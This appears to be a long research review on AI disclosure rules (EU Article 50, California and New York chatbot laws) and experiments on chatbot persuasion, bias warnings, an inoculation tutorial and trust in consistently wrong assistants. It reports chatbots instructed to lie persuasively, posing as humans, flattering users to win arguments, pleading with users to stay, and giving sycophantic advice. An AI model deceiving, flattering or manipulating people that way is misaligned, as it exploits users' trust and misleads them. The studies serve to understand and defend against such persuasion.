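Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, not only companion chatbots. Developers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. The article also requires labels on some AI-generated content.

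| Rule | Starts | Protects | Requirement about being human |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | All ages | Notice at the start and every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All ages | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled |
| EU, Article 50 | August 2026 | All ages | Notice unless it is obvious |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | Under 18 | No suggestion that the chatbot is human |
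| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | Under 18 | Periodic notice, and reasonable measures against claims to be human |

Only two American laws deal with what the chatbot itself claims, and both protect only minors. A confused 76-year-old man would still get a notice from the company, but the chatbot might contradict it.

### Does knowing make people harder to persuade?

If people are harmed because they don't know they are dealing with a machine, telling them should change how they respond. Researchers have mostly tested this with persuasion, which is easier than dependence to measure in one sitting.

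In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

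The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. So the label might have reduced the effect, but probably by less than a fifth. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

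The label informed people about who wrote the argument, but they found the argument no less convincing. Without a label, 31% thought that an AI had written it, 39% thought that a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the label, 94.6% correctly believed that an AI had written it.

These conditions favoured the AI. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, and "expert AI model" is a more flattering description than a legal notice would use. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

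Labels don't seem to matter much in conversation either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o try to argue people out of conspiracy theories and other beliefs that most experts reject. The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they would be talking to an AI and others that they would be talking to an "expert", and participants then had two rounds of conversation (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*). Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 6, whichever description participants had heard. However, only 45% of the people promised an expert later described their partner as human, so many in that group may not have been deceived.

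In an experiment described by Hedrih, researchers divided 5,150 people into four groups, two of which talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration policy. The chatbot posed as a human with one group and identified itself as an AI with the other. It was about equally persuasive in both, immediately afterwards and five weeks later. Study participants may regard an AI as more neutral than they would a political campaign's chatbot, so labelling a chatbot as an AI could matter more outside the laboratory.

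### When a label might matter more

Other research suggests that labels have more effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI rather than a health authority. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes in its full title that chatbots do this "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". That suggests that chatbots can change people's beliefs even though being recognised as AI makes them less persuasive.

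The findings probably differ partly because researchers measured different things. A person can rate a source poorly and still be persuaded by its argument. In one study from the survey, people thought less of an adviser after learning it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. The experiments that measured opinions before and after reading or talking are better evidence of persuasion than those that asked people what they thought of the message.

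The kind of argument probably matters too. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages full of evidence, and they expect a label to weaken personal-sounding messages more. This seems right, because a statistic about student athletes is equally relevant whoever cites it, but the bots on r/ChangeMyView that posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor would have been much less persuasive if each comment had carried an AI label.

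In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had a chatbot give 508 people information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with or without a disclaimer that its training data were uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. The result is only weak evidence about notices that a chatbot is not human, since the disclaimer concerned the quality of the information, but it suggests that a general warning about errors may not make people more careful. Greussing and colleagues note that a disclaimer works only if people notice and remember it, and they may not.

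In their second study, with 1,059 people, participants rated a human scientist as more trustworthy than an AI chatbot and the scientist's information as more credible. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because many people think of machines as objective. So people care who is speaking when asked to rate a source, even if a label rarely changes how much an argument persuades them.

None of these experiments tested whether a notice reduces attachment or dependence, the main worry about companion apps. The indirect evidence from these apps is not encouraging. Replika users grow attached to something they know is software, and people who knew Jessie was an AI still stayed when it pleaded with them.

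### The dispute over reminders

Reminders are meant for people who knew at the start that they were talking to a machine but may no longer have it in mind. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in February 2026 that repeatedly telling isolated people that their chatbot companion is not human could make their distress worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper. They don't oppose all reminders, but they want companies to word and time them carefully.

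They also worry about privacy. They argue that people reminded that a chatbot is artificial may confide more in it, perhaps without realising that their confessions lack the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026). This might happen because a program seems unlikely to gossip or be shocked. A notice could include a warning that the company may keep what the user writes.

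The argument about distress is plausible but untested. A lonely person who already knows that a companion is software learns nothing from the reminder, and may hear it as a comment on having nobody else to talk to. But someone developing a delusion that the chatbot is conscious might benefit from the reminder, or might ask the chatbot whether it is true. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best.

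The three-hour interval makes the question more pressing because the reminder would mainly reach the small group who talk for hours on end, which may well include the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have in mind. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day, so people like them would almost never see a reminder. Even heavy users could miss it, because SB 243 does not define a "continuing" interaction, and an operator might restart the three-hour count whenever someone closes the app.

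A company could test these reminders by randomly assigning consenting adult users to receive no reminder, New York's plain statement, or California's statement with a suggestion to take a break, and comparing their mood and chatbot use over several months. Short trials with new users would not be enough, because the people most likely to be hurt are those who have already had a companion chatbot for a long time.

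### Reasons to tell people anyway

There is a case for disclosure even if it doesn't make people harder to persuade. Gallegos and colleagues mention that labels can help people make informed decisions about what they read, though their experiment did not test this. A vegetarian wants to know that a soup contains beef stock even if she can't taste it. Similarly, someone may not want to spend an evening arguing with a program, however good its arguments are, and without a notice they can't make that choice.

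Disclosure also makes impersonation harder. Few people can reliably recognise a well-instructed chatbot by talking to it, so most depend on the operator to tell them. Some uses of chatbots work only if the user believes the chatbot is human, such as persuading someone to travel to meet a woman who does not exist. A small notice at the top of the screen is a weak remedy for this, and a rule that chatbots must answer truthfully when asked whether they are human would be much better. There is little reason to limit that rule to children, although it would need an exception for fiction and roleplay that the user has clearly requested.

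Consent is another reason to require disclosure. The members of r/ChangeMyView had agreed to let strangers challenge their opinions, but not to let researchers test persuasive software on them. They could reasonably object even if the bots' arguments were sound and labeling the bots would have changed nobody's mind.

### Telling people what it is and what it wants

SB 243, New York's first law and Article 50's rule for chatbots all require notice that people are dealing with a machine. None of them requires notice of whose interests the machine serves or what it is designed to get people to do. SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but that disclosure doesn't cover what the company wants from users.

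SB 1119 comes closer to addressing operators' motives, through two protections that apply only to children. It requires operators to label any advertising they show to a child. It also bans presenting purchases as necessary to the relationship, because a companion chatbot's affection can be a sales technique.

Some evidence suggests that telling people about a chatbot's motive has more effect than telling them it is not human. In the shopping experiments, an explicit label helped more people detect the chatbot's bias, though most still missed it. People warned that a chatbot was politically biased rated it as less persuasive, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

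A rule requiring chatbots to disclose their purpose would be harder to enforce. Anyone can open an app and check whether it identifies itself as an AI, but only someone with access to the company's instructions can check its purpose. Companies would also be tempted to use vague wording, such as "may reflect commercial partnerships". A workable rule would probably have to be narrow, and could require operators to disclose when someone has paid for a recommendation or when they have instructed a chatbot to keep users talking. Auditors could compare these disclosures with the company's contracts and written instructions, but they would miss clingy behavior that the model had picked up in training without anyone asking for it.

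## Two kinds of preparation tested against persuasive chatbots

An AI label may do little to weaken a chatbot's arguments, but a warning about the chatbot's political leaning or a lesson in how chatbots work might do more. Researchers tested both ideas in December 2025. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University told Americans that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed, while a team at Northeastern University had people act out a language model's training. Both approaches seem to have made people harder to persuade, but that doesn't always leave people better informed, because chatbots are often right.

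### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for people who held beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Of the people they first recruited, 93% held at least one of six such beliefs. Each of the 2,144 people in the final sample discussed one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1, a version of ChatGPT, for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

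Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first saw only a waiting screen. The second read a general caution that no AI system is perfectly neutral. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The fourth read a similar warning with facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans in this group read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump.

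| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 | |
| General caution | About 1.17 | None detectable |
| Warning about the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Warning with facts about Altman and a photo | 0.86 | 28% |

The plausible ranges for the strongest warning (16% to 40%) and the lighter one (9% to 35%) overlap, so the material about Altman may have added nothing. Complete reversals also became rarer. Of the people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% dropped it entirely after seeing the waiting screen, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. People who read that warning still moved almost three-quarters as far as people who read nothing.

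The transcripts give some idea of how the warning worked. The researchers had another language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which person had argued more and which had been more dismissive. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had lost interest or dismissed the chatbot's points. They seem to have treated the conversation as a debate and looked for counterarguments.

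### The cost of the warning

In this experiment the chatbot was correcting mistakes, so the people who resisted it kept more of their wrong beliefs. A few of the "misconceptions" are debatable. For example, the belief that the government should cut spending in hard times, as a household would, is partly a view about what governments ought to do. But on questions such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves, the warning mostly led people to resist accurate information.

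The warning also didn't need to be accurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leans left and Democrats that it leans right, which can't both be true overall. The research they cite tends to find a left-wing slant, so the warning to Democrats is more doubtful. That warning still had the numerically larger effect, but the difference could easily be chance. In the debriefing printed in an earlier version of the paper, they told participants that research on the direction of these biases was inconclusive.

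A politician could use the same kind of warning to stop supporters from believing a chatbot that corrects their party's false claims. Trump already calls AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have complained that it reproduces human prejudice. The warnings in the experiment also slightly reduced people's general trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to use one again to challenge their own opinions, which could keep them from hearing good arguments as well as bad ones.

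### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to prepare people without telling them that any particular chatbot was biased. Their tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has the user play the part of a language model in training. The user predicts the next word, imitates example answers, then chooses which of two acceptable replies would earn the higher rating. Each choice raises or lowers a running score, and short notes explain ideas such as hallucination. People in the comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

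Each of the 274 American participants then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without offering a cause, in a scenario adapted from one of OpenAI's manipulation tests. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and promoted some options as "Featured".

| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded after the history video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
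|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Money for no stated cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Choice of a promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

Persuasion was lower after LLMimic in all three scenarios, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. With only 34 to 54 people in each group, the study was unlikely to detect an effect of ordinary size in a single scenario.

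### What "42% lower odds" means

Fan and colleagues report that the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by an estimated 42%, after adjusting for factors such as education and experience with AI. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded.

Suppose a chatbot would normally persuade 50% of people. The odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. Multiplying by 0.58 lowers the odds to 0.58, which is a probability of 0.58 ÷ 1.58, or about 37%. If the chatbot would normally persuade only 20%, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. They fall to 0.145, which is a probability of 0.145 ÷ 1.145, or about 13%.

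| Persuaded without the tutorial | Best estimate with it | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 26% to 49% |
| 20% | 13% | 8% to 19% |

So the tutorial would stop the first chatbot from persuading about 13 people in 100, and the second from persuading about 7 in 100. These estimates are uncertain because the plausible values of the multiplier run from 0.35 to 0.96. At 0.35 the tutorial would prevent about half of the successful persuasion, and at 0.96 it would prevent almost none.

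It may not help at all. When Fan and colleagues also adjusted for which chatbot people met, the upper end of the range rose to 0.99, where 1 would mean no effect. A simple comparison of the overall rates, 59.4% and 48.2%, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result is promising, but somebody should repeat the study with several times as many people before schools or companies rely on it.

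No money changed hands either. The researchers told participants to behave as if the situation were real, but also that they would not lose anything. Both groups took part under these conditions, so this doesn't explain the difference by itself. However, people who had just finished a tutorial that covered AI persuasion might have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist, and they had nothing to lose by refusing a simulated request.

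### Better knowledge did not explain the result

Neither participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge nor their trust in AI explained why LLMimic made them harder to persuade. The LLMimic group rated themselves higher on ten statements about AI, scoring 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4 for the other group, but people with higher scores were no less likely to be persuaded. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups and also didn't predict who was persuaded.

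The scores measure what people think they know, so this result doesn't show that knowledge is useless. In the study of AI-written articles, readers who did no better than chance were almost as confident as the experts. A short test of whether people could predict a chatbot's behaviour would have been a better measure of knowledge. The two groups also gave themselves similar scores for noticing when AI influences them and for preventing it. If LLMimic made people better at resisting persuasion, they don't seem to have realised it.

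### When knowing about bias did not help

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people who recognised a chatbot's political bias were swayed just as much as those who didn't. In it, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, they learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In another, they played a mayor dividing up a city's budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

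The researchers did not randomly assign people to notice the bias, so this doesn't prove that noticing it is useless. Chatbots that pushed harder may have been both more recognisably biased and more persuasive, which would hide any benefit of noticing. Only 101 people noticed, so the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. Fisher and colleagues found some signs, mainly among Democrats, that people who said they knew more about AI were less affected, but they treat this as an idea for further research.

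In a Cornell study, the researchers decided whom to warn, which avoids the problem of who happens to notice. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people in two experiments write short essays on subjects such as the death penalty. As they typed, some of them saw suggested phrases that the researchers had biased towards one side (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale. Roughly three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

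In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Accounts differ on how direct the warning was. Naaman describes telling people that the AI would be biased, while Science News compares the message to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

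Autocomplete may also be unusually hard to resist because it affects what people write. Reading the same arguments as a list changed people's opinions less, and even the 30% or so of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have inferred their opinions from their own essays, or adjusted their opinions to match. Unlike DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, who could argue with ChatGPT, someone finishing a sentence has no opponent. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, which seems sensible.

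Some warnings do work, however, and their wording can matter even when the information is the same. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to make medical decisions with advice from an AI. They told everyone how often the AI was wrong, giving some people its accuracy and others its risk of error. People who read about the risk of error were less likely to follow incorrect suggestions or to pick up the AI's biases.

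### An opponent, a training process or a tactic

The general caution in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no detectable effect, while the warnings that named the other party did. People were evidently put on guard by the idea that the chatbot favoured their opponents, rather than by bias alone.

A warning that a chatbot is biased could work in two ways. People might correct for the bias, or they might become suspicious of everything an opponent says. A Republican who believes that ChatGPT leans left has a reason to doubt its arguments for immigration, but should find it more credible when it argues against rent control, because that goes against its supposed bias. The warnings still weakened persuasion after the researchers accounted for whether a misconception fitted the person's party, which looks more like general suspicion than correction for bias.

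A further test would be to warn people that a chatbot favours their own party, which none of the four groups were told. People who correct for bias should still discount its arguments, while people who merely distrust opponents would become less wary.

LLMimic's effect is harder to attribute to one cause because the tutorial taught two things at once. Participants went through the stages of training, but they also saw examples of manipulative language, composed persuasive messages about losing weight, and learned how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details. The history video was not designed to teach any of this. The effect could therefore come from understanding training, recognising tactics, or both.

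Understanding how a model is trained may not have been enough. In the experiment with the fictitious model Theta, a video explaining word prediction did not reduce people's overall reliance on the model. Practice with persuasive tactics seems a more likely cause, and practice also helped children resist strangers. But the children rehearsed refusing, while LLMimic's users practised persuading. Researchers could settle this by comparing the full tutorial with a version without persuasion and a separate lesson on persuasion alone.

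According to persuasion knowledge research, people resist persuasion best when they recognise both the tactic and the motive behind it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that disclosed both. The notice stated which position the chatbot would try to make people support, showed the chatbot's full instructions and explained that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. The researchers compared this notice with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person. The paper's main finding is that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

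*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used much shorter warnings. The general warning explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A more specific version added which side the AI was about to argue for. Even the general version mentioned motives and manipulation, unlike the caution that had no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. That difference could be important and would be easy to test.

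### Distrust and discernment

Good preparation should help people resist false arguments while still accepting sound ones. Researchers often call this ability discernment. One simple measure is the share of sound arguments a person accepts minus the share of unsound ones. Suppose people accept 60% of each, so their discernment is zero. A warning that lowers both figures to 40% makes them more resistant but leaves their discernment at zero. A lesson that lowers only the figure for unsound arguments to 40% raises their discernment to 20 points.

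General distrust can also do more harm than good when a chatbot is mostly accurate. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims and 81 are true, roughly the proportion found in the large British study of political persuasion. A listener who accepts half of each kind believes about 40 true claims and 10 false ones. If a warning makes them 28% less likely to accept each claim, they avoid about 3 false beliefs but miss about 11 true ones. The warning might still be worthwhile if the false claims were dangerous, such as bad advice about a drug. It would also be worthwhile if the chatbot belonged to a fraudster and hardly any of its claims were true.

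We can't tell from DiGiuseppe and Robison's results whether their warning improved discernment, because the chatbot argued only for the economists' view. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested another way of discrediting a source, a 301-word passage about the limitations of AI, including its ability to invent statistics, quotes and studies. The passage is right about this, but it gives readers who can't check a chatbot's statistics as much reason to doubt the real ones as the invented ones.

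The evidence on LLMimic is a little more encouraging but still weak. People who had done the tutorial were about 6 or 7 percentage points less likely to give money, both to the charity and to the chatbot with no cause, which looks like general resistance. Among those who did give, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($72 against $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). This pattern is consistent with discernment, but the second comparison involves only 11 people in each group, all spending imaginary money.

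Fan and colleagues also see discernment in the hotel scenario, where people who had done the tutorial rated the chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible. But the truthfulness rating came from a question about whether people had enough information to make an informed decision, and the social responsibility rating came from one about their attitude to AI persuasion in general, so the ratings don't quite measure either quality. People who had done the tutorial also spent about two and a half minutes longer with the hotel chatbot, so they may simply have learned more about the hotels. Fewer of them chose a promoted hotel, but a promoted hotel could be a good choice.

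Researchers could test discernment by reusing the design of the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which the chatbot argued both for and against the theories. They could first give half of the participants LLMimic or a warning. If the preparation works as it should, those participants would be harder to talk into a false theory but just as easy to talk out of one.

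## A consistently wrong assistant: how individuals learn to distrust advice

Few people are warned or taught about chatbots before they use one, so most have to learn from experience how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works by giving some people an assistant that was wrong every time.

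### Five questions and an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The questions were so hard that people did about as well as if they had guessed. The researchers then chose five questions for each participant to discuss by text, one at a time, with "an advisor". Participants answered each question again after discussing it. The researchers had told them that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

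In the first three experiments, the researchers instructed the adviser, GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and to lie if that helped. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

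In Experiment 1, 123 psychology undergraduates saw the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 did not. In both experiments, each student's last question was one they had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 203 students to conversations with or without this feedback, and made the last question much harder for the assistant, which had to talk each student out of the correct answer they were most confident in (95% on average).

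Share of people who switched to the assistant's answer in the last conversation:

| Last question | Feedback | Assistant right in all of the first four | Right in half | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | | 48% |

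With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

The 61% is less alarming than it looks, because someone who is nearly guessing may change their answer anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance on those questions, compared with about 3% in Experiment 3.

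It seems more worrying that the assistant talked 67% of these students out of a correct answer. They had seen it proved right four times, so trusting it was reasonable. From the feedback, they learned how reliable it had been, but that didn't help them recognise its first mistake.

### One student's five conversations

An imaginary student, Maya, shows why feedback matters. She asks her assistant questions from the study's list, and it argues for the wrong answer every time.

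| Question | Maya's first answer | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will a brim-full bath overflow when the ice floating in it melts? | No (sure, right) | Yes |
| Do sinks generally drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres? | Yes (sure, wrong) | Yes |
| Is 0.999 recurring equal to 1? | Yes (sure, right) | No |
| Are there more legal chess positions than atoms in the universe? | Yes (sure, wrong) | Yes |
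| If you move a rock from a floating canoe into the pool, does the water level rise or fall? | Fall (unsure, right) | Rise |

If Maya gets feedback, she learns after the first conversation that the bath won't overflow. After the second, she learns that she and the assistant were both wrong about sinks. By the time they discuss the canoe, she has seen the assistant be wrong all four times. She may still accept its answer, because it seems obvious that putting a rock in a pool raises the water, but she has a good reason to doubt it.

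Without feedback, Maya can judge the assistant only by her own answers. If she sticks to them, she will think it was wrong about the bath and the decimal but right about sinks and chess, and score it two out of four. If her friend Leo gave the same first answers but had an assistant that is always right, it would agree with him about the bath and the decimal and disagree about sinks and chess, so he would also score it two out of four. The researchers built this balance into the experiment, which leaves Maya and Leo only the quality of the arguments to judge by.

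People did learn something from the arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right assistant won 83% of its disagreements and the always-wrong one won 53%. Afterwards, participants rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors. But on questions they were unsure about, they followed both assistants equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

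### Trust that starts high

Most people followed the assistant from the start, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 1, when people disagreed with the always-wrong assistant, they followed it 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the assistant that was right half the time, the rate fell from 77% to 54%. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5, the rate was 83% in the first conversation, so a good record had little room to raise it.

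Blind faith in computers probably explains only a small part of this. In Experiment 3, 42% of the students who had a conversation with the AI switched on the last question, compared with 17% of those who only got a message giving its answer. The AI's arguments evidently explain much of the switching, perhaps because a chatbot can supply so many so quickly. A good argument is persuasive from the first conversation, before the assistant has a track record, and people have no reason to discount the next one until they find out that an earlier one led them to a wrong answer.

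Even the students who got feedback were unsure why the assistant kept failing. Those with the always-wrong assistant thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9), which was the true explanation. Many of the ChatGPT users whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed attributed its false statements to incompetence, and this experiment suggests that repeated errors won't necessarily change such users' minds.

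### Advice from a chatbot and from a stranger

Experiment 4 recruited American adults online and had some of them act as advisers, to compare people with GPT-5 in that role. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 50% of the time.

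The human advisers were ordinary participants who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned them, and about half the time they had rejected that answer themselves. The study therefore compared a chatbot with a random stranger, so its results are weak evidence of how people would weigh a chatbot's advice against their doctor's.

A good record helped only the AI. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. A likely reason is that human advisers often defended true answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Someone who hears that and then learns that the answer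 was right may reasonably think the adviser was lucky.

These results seem to conflict with what people report about their trust in AI. In their study of political knowledge, Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys in which most people did not trust AI to provide medical care or legal advice. In Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions*, an early report on a pilot study, people trusted identical cybersecurity advice less when it was attributed to an AI. But the Utrecht researchers changed only the source, whereas GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and used far more mathematics. Afterwards, 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI, so, as in the labelling experiments, people could recognise an AI and still be persuaded.

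### When the truth had an advantage

If false arguments were generally less convincing than true ones, people would have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that the difference depended on how confident people were in their first answer. When people were 50% confident, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against the truth. When they were 90% confident, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points.

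Confidence protected correct answers much more than wrong ones. As the confidence of people who were right rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success in talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. The AI could still correct 77% of people who were 90% sure of a wrong answer. Knowledge therefore seems to help people resist a false argument, but people usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

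Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. The researchers had another language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, then compared conversations that participants had begun in similar ways. When the AI's first message praised the participant's intelligence or reasoning, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into about 71%. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so the AI may have praised people who already seemed likely to agree. GPT-5 also flattered much less than GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive.

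People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade. Those who said they had studied the subject were not.

### Would people learn faster if it mattered?

Nobody paid the participants for correct answers, and their conversations were short, averaging little more than a minute in Experiment 1. With something at stake, they might have argued harder or noticed more.

Other experiments suggest that financial stakes only partly offset the effect of a chatbot's wrong advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about tiny visual details in films, which their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without the chatbot answered "I don't know" 32% of the time, compared with 2% for people who could consult it. When each answer could win or lose them ten cents, the figures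 were 41% and 8%. Payment also raised the share of correct answers among people with the chatbot from 11% to 16%, but paid people without it got 27% right.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) combined payment with feedback after every answer. Their 450 participants solved reasoning puzzles and could ask a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Those who got neither payment nor feedback rejected 20% of the wrong answers they received. Those who got both rejected 42%, though they still followed more than half. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious.

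It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the laboratory. The experiments without feedback used only students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. All the questions had known answers, and people may defend a political or moral view more stubbornly than a guess about a fact. Participants had only five conversations in one sitting, whereas someone who uses the same chatbot for months might see it contradict itself or get something wrong that they know well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives some reason for hope, because in a quiz with a reward, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not.

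On the other hand, Maya's feedback was much better than people normally get. It was immediate and always correct, and it left no doubt about whose advice had failed.

### Where mistakes stay hidden

Experience can correct what a person believes about a chatbot only if they find out when it was wrong. Programmers often find out because the code crashes, and so does someone who follows a chatbot's directions to a restaurant that has closed. Someone who takes its advice about a diet or a pension may wait years for the result, which will also depend on many other things. With a political argument, there may never be a result that shows whether the chatbot was right.

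People often follow AI advice on personal problems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, and they were no less likely to follow it when more was at stake. Yet their well-being was no better than the comparison group's.

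The researchers could discover this only because they had a comparison group. A man who follows a chatbot's advice about his marriage learns very little about the chatbot from what happens next. If he feels better two weeks later, he will probably give the advice some credit, because he can't know how he would have felt after talking about fishing instead. If the marriage gets worse, he can't tell whether the advice was bad or the marriage was already failing.

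When people can't see clear results, they judge advice by other signs of quality. Research that Jones and colleagues cite found that people trust an adviser more when it confidently agrees with them. In their own experiment, agreement was no guide to quality, because every assistant agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, so someone who judges real chatbots by agreement may come to trust one because it flatters them.

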